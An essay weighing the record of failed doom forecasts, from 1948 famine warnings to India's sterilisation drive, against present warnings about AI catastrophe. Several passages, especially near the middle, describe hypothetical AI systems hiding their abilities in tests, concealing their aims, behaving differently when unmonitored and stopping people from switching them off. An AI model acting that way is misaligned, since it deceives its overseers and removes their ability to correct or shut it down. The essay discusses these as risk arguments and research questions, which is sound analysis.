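Alexander adds that some forecasts of mass death have come true, and names the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. Of these, only the war was clearly predicted well in advance. Harper (2024), in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, quotes a 1924 essay in which Winston Churchill imagined a bomb the size of an orange that could destroy a block of buildings. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attacks from the air. Bombers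 did burn cities, and tens of millions of people died, but European civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century.

Baldwin's forecast was therefore right if judged as a prediction of mass death, but wrong if judged as a prediction of the end of civilisation. Sceptics usually judge past warnings by the second, harsher standard. An AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also fall short of that standard, but few people would call the warning a false alarm.

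Warnings that people acted on also complicate the count of failed forecasts. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that wheat growers would run out of nitrogen fertiliser, and chemists responded by making ammonia in factories. When scientists found that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. It would be odd to count either warning as a failure. Ehrlich's defenders, however, cannot say that people averted the famines he forecast by acting on his warnings. Human Progress' *Predictions of the End of the World, Redux* (2025) points out that population and economic output kept growing, and that the famines also did not occur in countries without coercive birth control.

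In a passage of *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo counts only warnings that many relevant experts supported. Of the four he lists, he scores a Malthusian crisis as false, and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war as real dangers that people wholly or partly averted. Petillo admits that he worked from memory, and his verdict on nuclear war assumes that such a war would have ended civilisation, which Landau-Taylor denies. Four cases, one of them disputed, are too few to establish a rate of accuracy, but they suggest that expert warnings have been right more often than the usual lists imply.

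### Which past cases resemble AI?

A base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases it is taken from, and a different class can completely change the answer. If AI catastrophe belongs with beliefs that a new world, good or evil, is about to arrive, the rate is close to zero, because almost none of those beliefs came true. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, also includes species that died out after a more capable species appeared. Many of the world's largest land animals vanished soon after humans reached their continents. If AI catastrophe belongs with those extinctions, the rate is far from zero.

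Freitas Groff combines estimates from several classes with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A single zero would make the result zero, so he replaces it with the next most extreme value. He also gives some classes less weight by intuition. The final figure therefore depends heavily on his judgement about which comparisons are good, which is what people already disagree about.

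Some writers conclude that AI fits no reference class. *You are moving out of your reference class*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that ordinary base rates can be far too conservative for something without precedent. But anyone with an extravagant forecast can make the same argument, and most people who have said that this time was different were wrong.

Past doom forecasts are evidence about how far to trust people who make warnings, while the extinct animals are evidence about what happens when something more capable arrives. A person can therefore accept that doomsayers are unreliable and still think that being outmatched is dangerous.

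It also matters why past forecasts failed. Edgy Optimist's *False Prophets of Doom*, written after Ehrlich's death in March 2026, argues that people have invented their way out of trouble so persistently that any forecast must account for it. That is fair for famine, but Crawford's draft explains why it may not apply to AI: human intelligence beat drought and disease because nature was not planning against it, whereas a hostile AI could make its own plans.

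### Forecasts that nobody could have recorded

*Memetic Judo #1* also raises an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to record them. Humanity can go extinct only once, and nobody would then be left to add the correct forecast to a list.

If ten independent famine alarms each had an even chance of coming true, the chance that all ten would fail is one in 1,024, so ten failures would be strong evidence that the real danger was much smaller. But if the alarms were about extinction, anyone alive to check would find that all ten had failed, whether the danger each time was 50 per cent or 1 per cent, because only survivors can record history. Harper quotes a character in a Jeanette Winterson novel who calls history "a record of our survival".

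| Forecast | If it had come true, or did | Would people be left to record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass famine (Osborn, Vogt, Ehrlich) | Hundreds of millions dead, billions alive | Yes |
| Bombing ends European civilisation (Baldwin) | Europe in ruins | Yes |
| Nuclear fallout kills everyone | No survivors | No |
| AI takes permanent control | People alive but powerless | Probably |
| AI kills everyone | No survivors | No |

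So the effect doesn't excuse the failed forecasts of Osborn, Vogt or Ehrlich. The famines they predicted would have left billions of witnesses who could have recorded that the forecasts were right. Ehrlich came close to predicting extinction. In the remark that McKenzie quotes, he went on to define "the end" as an utter breakdown of the planet's capacity to support humanity. But even that would have taken years, and many people would have lived to see it happening.

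This weakens the sceptic's argument. The failed famine forecasts are sound evidence, but they concern a different kind of disaster. Failed forecasts of extinction are closer to the most extreme warning about AI, but they are weaker evidence.

The record may still be evidence about the risk, even though only survivors can observe it. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have wondered about it if they had hit him. Likewise, people who were alive in 1960 and survived the Cold War can infer that a fatal war was not certain. Philosophers dispute how much this kind of reasoning can show.

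### What an alarm is worth

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how a bad record affects a warning. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new technologies are harmful, and that people raise the alarm about 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 80 per cent of the harmless ones.

- Harmful, with an alarm: 90
- Harmless, with an alarm: 720
- Chance of harm, given an alarm: 90 ÷ (90 + 720) = 11.1%

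If one technology in ten is harmful and eight out of nine alarms are false, hearing an alarm still raises the chance of harm slightly, from 10 to about 11 per cent. An alarm could lower the chance only if people were more likely to raise it over a harmless technology than over a harmful one, and the catalogues of failed forecasts don't try to show that. A poor record makes an alarm nearly worthless as evidence, so the danger remains about as likely as it was before the alarm.

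The 720 false alarms do not weaken other evidence. Suppose a laboratory test gives a result five times as likely if the technology is harmful as if it is harmless. The odds of harm were 1 to 8 after the alarm, and they are now 5 to 8, a probability of about 38 per cent. If the people who ran the test also keep raising alarms, a sceptic can reasonably ask someone else to repeat it.

McKenzie doubted in 2023 that anyone was close to building a superhuman AI. The blogger wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that by November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expected an AI that could match an AI company's researchers some time in 2027. Ehrlich's record of failed forecasts was the same in both years.

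Much therefore depends on the starting figure, 10 per cent in the example, and people disagree widely about it. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly people with excellent forecasting records, put it at 0.12 per cent. Their odds differ by a factor of about 200. The alarm in the example changes the odds by a factor of only 1.125, so disagreement over how much to trust alarms could not explain the gap.

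Sceptics are right that the number and fame of the people who are worried should not persuade anyone much. Landau-Taylor is also right that forecasters have often gone from showing that a disaster is possible to announcing that it is near. Crawford's draft divides the case for AI doom into three claims: AI will become a superintelligent agent, its goals will differ from ours, and every countermeasure will fail. The history of failed forecasts is a good reason to demand separate evidence for each claim, and to distrust anyone whose dates are more exact than the evidence allows. Lewis goes further and dismisses the claims without examining them, which the record does not justify.

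Believers in AI risk also use one-sided lists of examples. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* describes Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares citing Chernobyl and the Titanic as disasters that the people in charge refused to believe in. These two disasters prove no more about AI than Ehrlich's failed forecasts do. Alexander admits he has liked a similar argument, that Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one.

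### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

Some critics set aside the older failed forecasts and say that people who work on AI safety have their own record of false alarms, because companies keep releasing new models and no catastrophe has followed. They often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back for some months in 2019. But OpenAI was mainly worried that people would use it for disinformation and other abuse, and did not predict a catastrophe.

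The dates in most of the better-known forecasts of catastrophe have not yet passed. McKenzie quotes Yudkowsky as saying that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Most of those children will start kindergarten in about 2028. *AI 2027* gave median dates between 2028 and 2032 for human-level AI, though its title encouraged people to expect it sooner. Yudkowsky now refuses to give dates. That may be honest, but it doesn't answer McKenzie's best question: by what date, if nothing has happened, would Yudkowsky admit to being wrong?

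Other researchers do give odds and dates. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, wrote in 2026 that he saw a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance of a broader outcome, in which AI will within a year have left ordinary people dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting wars and plagues. Such statements are easier to check than anything in Osborn or Vogt, though wennerberg finds their calm tone unsettling.

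Shlegeris gives a quiet year an 80 per cent chance, so one quiet year would not refute him. Someone who now thinks he is as likely to be right as a sceptic who sees no risk should, after a quiet year, give Shlegeris about a 44 per cent chance of being right and the sceptic 56 per cent. If he made the same forecast five years running and nothing happened, his share would fall to about 25 per cent.

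## Do AI warnings repeat the mistakes of 1948?

A failed forecast counts more heavily against a new one if both contain the same mistake. Critics can charge Osborn and Vogt with four mistakes. They extended trends without allowing for people's ability to adapt, treated crop yields as almost fixed, and gave few dates or tests that could prove them wrong. Vogt in particular also called for drastic remedies on uncertain grounds.

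Yudkowsky and Soares make the starkest case for alarm about AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped). El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, replies that this would require a chain of events that nobody has observed. An AI would have to improve itself in a runaway process, become far more intelligent than people, and then pursue goals that kill them.

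### Trends and adaptation

AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September. By his account, events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts.

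People who expected AI progress to stall were wrong, but not every forecast was too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40 per cent on FrontierMath for 2025, when the actual score was 40.7 per cent.

Forecasters can be right about what AI will be able to do and still be wrong about the harm it will cause. Population grew faster than Osborn expected, which by his reasoning should have made hunger worse, but he also misjudged how people would respond, and they ate better. Todd notes that forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so even its economic effects have lagged behind its test scores.

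People adapt to scarcity partly through prices. Human Progress explains that when a raw material runs short and its price rises, mining companies look for new deposits, manufacturers turn to substitutes, and consumers buy something else. Food works in a similar way. A shortage usually builds over months or years, and anyone who can relieve it stands to make money.

A loss of control over AI might give no such warning. Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody knows when an AI would see a reason to hide its abilities in a test, or where the point of no return lies. An AI that concealed its aims would look like a good product, so the company that made it would profit. Once the AI could stop people from switching it off, they could not learn from the mistake and try again.

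Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether people could adapt to new technology quickly enough. Von Neumann's most hopeful answer was that humanity had come through similar tests before. Nielsen agrees that people have coped surprisingly well, but he fears that superintelligence would create new dangers faster than anyone could deal with them.

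El Louadi expects AI harms to arrive gradually and engineers to fix them along the way. He points out that AI models have improved smoothly as companies added computing power. He regards the models' tendency to invent facts or flatter users as an ordinary engineering fault, and says standard techniques have cut the rate of catastrophic failures "by orders of magnitude year after year".

That last claim would be strong evidence, but he gives no source for it. His two graphs don't help much either. One shows a smooth line of "observed" progress, which he calculated from the growth in computing power using a formula that assumes smooth progress. A line drawn that way could not show a jump even if one had happened. The other shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, shrinking from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But the best models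 were already close to the maximum score of 100 per cent, which left little room for further gains. El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration.

Smooth progress can also lead to sudden harm. A prisoner digging a tunnel may advance the same distance every night without the guards noticing anything until he has escaped.

Nobody has shown that the danger from AI would stay hidden until too late. Vogt also dismissed good harvests as misleading, and the Ohio trials on eroded land showed that he had at least exaggerated. Researchers can run a similar check on AI by testing whether models behave worse when given signs that nobody is monitoring them. The warnings about AI are better than Vogt's on this point because they explain why adaptation might fail, but that explanation is a hypothesis, and El Louadi is entitled to ask for evidence.

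### What each side holds fixed

Vogt looked closely at population growth and erosion but hardly considered how fast crop yields could rise. A sceptic can argue that Yudkowsky and Soares make the same mistake by hardly considering how fast methods for controlling AI could improve.

Their thesis does hold those methods fixed, but they say so openly. It applies to a superintelligence built on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", and they write that the situation is not hopeless. To forecast doom, they must also assume that companies will build a superintelligence before anyone learns to control one, which depends on how fast each kind of work progresses. Todd's article shows how closely people measure the growth of AI's abilities, with dozens of benchmarks and forecasts. Progress in control is harder to measure, because a model that behaves well in a test may be safe or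 may only have recognised the test. So anyone who confidently forecasts doom is partly repeating Vogt's mistake of comparing a rate they know well with one they know much less about.

Sceptics have made the mistake too, by treating the limits of current AI as lasting. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd's example of such a problem is any of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd himself had given it a 7 per cent chance by the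 end of 2027.

El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that current models were "narrow" and that human researchers had devised every major advance in their design. Both statements describe AI at one moment, and they are no better a guide to its limits than American corn yields before 1937 were to how much corn could eventually yield.

### Dates and tests

El Louadi argues that harms people can already observe, such as lost jobs and biased output, meet the scientific standard of falsifiability, but that misaligned superintelligence does not. Although Yudkowsky and Soares give no date, their prediction would be proved wrong if a company built a superintelligence with something like today's methods and people survived. Vogt's conditional warning was harder to test, because nobody could say exactly how much change of course would be enough to prevent collapse.

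Nobody who takes the book seriously would want to run that test, and Nielsen explains why convincing evidence is also hard to get by other means. If people can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence, so the description is little evidence of what a superintelligence might discover. Publishing a plausible route might also help someone follow it. These obstacles are real, but they don't make the claim better supported. People should be less confident in a forecast that nobody can test than in one that has passed some tests.

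El Louadi's own standard has a similar defect. He would assign a low probability to catastrophe until there is "concrete, replicable evidence" of the abilities and failures it requires. That is reasonable for small failures, but nobody could replicate a fatal one. He also counts sixty years without an intelligence explosion as evidence against the idea, which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Good was describing what would happen after people built a machine better than they were at designing machines. Nobody built one in those sixty years, so his prediction wasn't tested.

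Definite dates make a forecast easier to check but no more likely to be right. *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas 2026) credits Ehrlich with being "remarkably specific" about how many people would starve and when, but he was wrong. AI forecasters can usefully predict the steps before a catastrophe, such as whether safety methods that work on weak models keep working on stronger ones. Forecasters who do this avoid the fault of the 1948 forecasts, though Yudkowsky and Soares avoid it only in principle.

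### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Nielsen adds that a strong enough argument that a danger is real will probably lead people to avert it, and the warning will then look mistaken. William Crookes's 1898 speech is the classic example of such a self-defeating prophecy, though the actual history is more complicated than the usual account.

Crookes told the British Association, a scientific society, that civilised nations were in "deadly peril of not having enough to eat". *Food from Air* (1930), a newspaper article, gives his figures. Only about 100 million acres of uncultivated land were suitable for wheat, and if the average yield stayed at 13.7 bushels an acre, farmers would need all of it by 1931, after which the world would run short. Crookes extended a trend and held yields fixed, just as Vogt did fifty years later. But he also said that to raise yields, chemists had to find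 a way to turn the nitrogen in the air into fertiliser.

Norwegian engineers used hydroelectric power to fix nitrogen from the air, though Discover's *The Nitrogen Bomb* says their plant made barely enough for Norway. The German chemist Fritz Haber found a better process in 1909, and Carl Bosch scaled it up for industry. Hydro's *1900*, a history by the Norwegian company that grew out of the early work, connects the search to Crookes's warning.

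No shortage came in 1931. Armstrong, who had heard the speech as a younger man, called Crookes a "romancer" in *Future Food Supply* in 1930. *Food from Air* credited nitrogen with making the world safe from famine. Neither verdict is quite right. By 1930 the world had too much wheat, and much of it came from newly ploughed land in Canada, Argentina and Australia, where farmers used little factory-made fertiliser. Crookes had underestimated the available land, so there was no famine in 1931 for his warning to prevent. His point about nitrogen proved correct later, when the population had grown too large for farmers to feed without factory-made fertiliser.

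Osborn and Vogt cannot claim as much credit as Crookes. They can claim some for drawing attention to soil erosion and DDT, but none for the harvests that proved them wrong. The Mexican wheat programme began before their books appeared, and Vogt told readers that inventions were stopgaps, whereas Crookes had asked scientists for an invention.

If AI turns out to be safe, some people will say the danger was imaginary and others will say the warnings averted it. They could settle part of the argument by finding out whether the engineers who made AI safe were responding to the warnings, and whether systems built without those engineers' methods went wrong.

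### Sterilisation in India and birth limits in China

The worst consequences of the population scare came from the remedies. In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency and suspended civil liberties. A sterilisation drive began in April 1976 and lasted ten months. Surgeons sterilised 8.3 million people in 1976–77, nearly double the official target of 4.3 million. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) reports that 6.2 million of these operations were vasectomies, up from about 1.5 million the year before. To fill their quotas, officials made ration cards, irrigation water, medical care and promotions depend on sterilisation, and in some places the police used force, according to the historian Matthew Connelly, quoted in Econlib (2008).

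Singh and Vincent compared the districts where sterilisations rose most with the rest, before and after the drive. They found no evidence that the drive lowered the birth rate. In the harder-hit districts, murders rose by about 17 per cent and reported rapes by about 33 per cent, and the difference lasted for decades. Some of the rise in rapes may reflect better reporting, and the comparison is valid only if the two groups of districts would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

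Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* came out in 1968, too late to have started this policy. Prakash's *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate* traces it to Indian economists and planners of the 1930s. American foundations and demographers joined them after independence. In 1966 the government began to pay for sterilisations. In 1967 Gandhi appointed a health minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, who wanted to sterilise every man with more than three children, but the cabinet refused. Demsas reports that Ehrlich wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments for a coercive campaign, so he encouraged an idea that an Indian minister had already proposed.

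Vogt's connection is weaker, and Osborn's is weaker still. Prakash describes how President Johnson's government used food aid as leverage for population control, which is close to what Vogt had demanded in 1948. The International Planned Parenthood Federation, which included Vogt's American organisation, was among the bodies that recommended the payments. Vogt therefore helped to lead a movement that pushed India towards coercion, but India would probably have had a population policy without him.

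China's leaders also had their own reasons for limiting births. Mao Zedong mocked Malthus in 1949 but by 1957 was calling for planned births. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) shows that coercion began in the early 1970s, when the government limited urban couples to two children and rural couples to three. Local officials tracked women's menstrual cycles and pressed those with unauthorised pregnancies to have abortions. As much as three-quarters of the fall in fertility since 1970 happened before the one-child policy began in 1980. In 1983, the harshest year, doctors performed about 53 million abortions, sterilisations and insertions of contraceptive devices, many of them against the woman's will. The government says its limits prevented 400 million births. The paper rejects that figure and attributes most of the later fall in fertility to economic development. China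 ended the policy in 2015 and has since tried to raise the birth rate, with little success.

Western influence on China is better documented than Western influence on India, but it came from the 1970s. Greenhalgh (2003) traces the core ideas of the one-child policy to the Club of Rome, the group behind *The Limits to Growth*. *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how Song Jian, a leading missile scientist, reworked the Club's methods and persuaded China's leaders that a limit of one child was the only scientific solution. According to Law & Liberty, Song picked up both *The Limits to Growth* and *The Population Bomb* in Helsinki. Since Ehrlich had learned from Vogt, *Road to Survival* is connected to the one-child policy, but only through several people who made their own choices, and the government that adopted the policy had already been forcing women to have abortions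 for years. ChinaFile adds that there was also a domestic motive, because Deng Xiaoping's target of roughly quadrupling income per person by 2000 looked out of reach unless births fell.

India's sterilization drive was wrong because it violated millions of people, and it would have been wrong even if famine had been coming. It also failed to achieve its purpose. A forecast can justify urgency without showing that a particular remedy works.

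### A needless pause and an ignored warning

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. The ban would restrict a fairly small number of companies and laboratories, and governments could lift it if it proved unnecessary. India's surgeons, by contrast, could not undo the sterilisations they performed. Enforcing the ban could still be drastic. In a 2023 article in Time, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

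A needless pause would delay whatever good AI can do, including new medicines. Human Progress makes the same point about the Club of Rome's 1972 advice to stop economic growth. If people had followed it, they would not now have the cheap solar panels and batteries they need to fight climate change. El Louadi thinks the warnings do harm even without a pause, because they draw money and attention away from present problems and let the largest companies pose as the only ones that can be trusted with AI. Companies ignored the March 2023 call for a moratorium, so nobody knows from experience how much harm one would do.

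About 8 in every thousand people die each year, or 66 million out of 8.3 billion. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a pause would delay it by five years.

- Lives lost to the pause: 66 million × 0.1 × 5 = 33 million
- Lives lost if AI kills everyone: 8.3 billion
- Break-even: 33 million ÷ 8.3 billion = 0.4%

On these numbers, a pause saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12 per cent, so by their estimate even a pause that removed all of it would lose more lives than it saved. The worried group put the risk at 20 per cent, which would make a pause worthwhile if it removed more than a fiftieth of it. If AI would prevent only a hundredth of deaths, the break-even point falls to 0.04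 percentage points, and even the sceptics should favour a pause that removed more than a third of the risk.

The calculation leaves out the chance that a pause would fail because some country ignored it, or would make matters worse by letting a more reckless developer take the lead. It also leaves out future generations. If they count, extinction becomes so much worse that almost any reduction in its probability seems to justify almost any sacrifice. Officials who believed that overpopulation threatened civilisation could have defended India's sterilisation camps in the same way.
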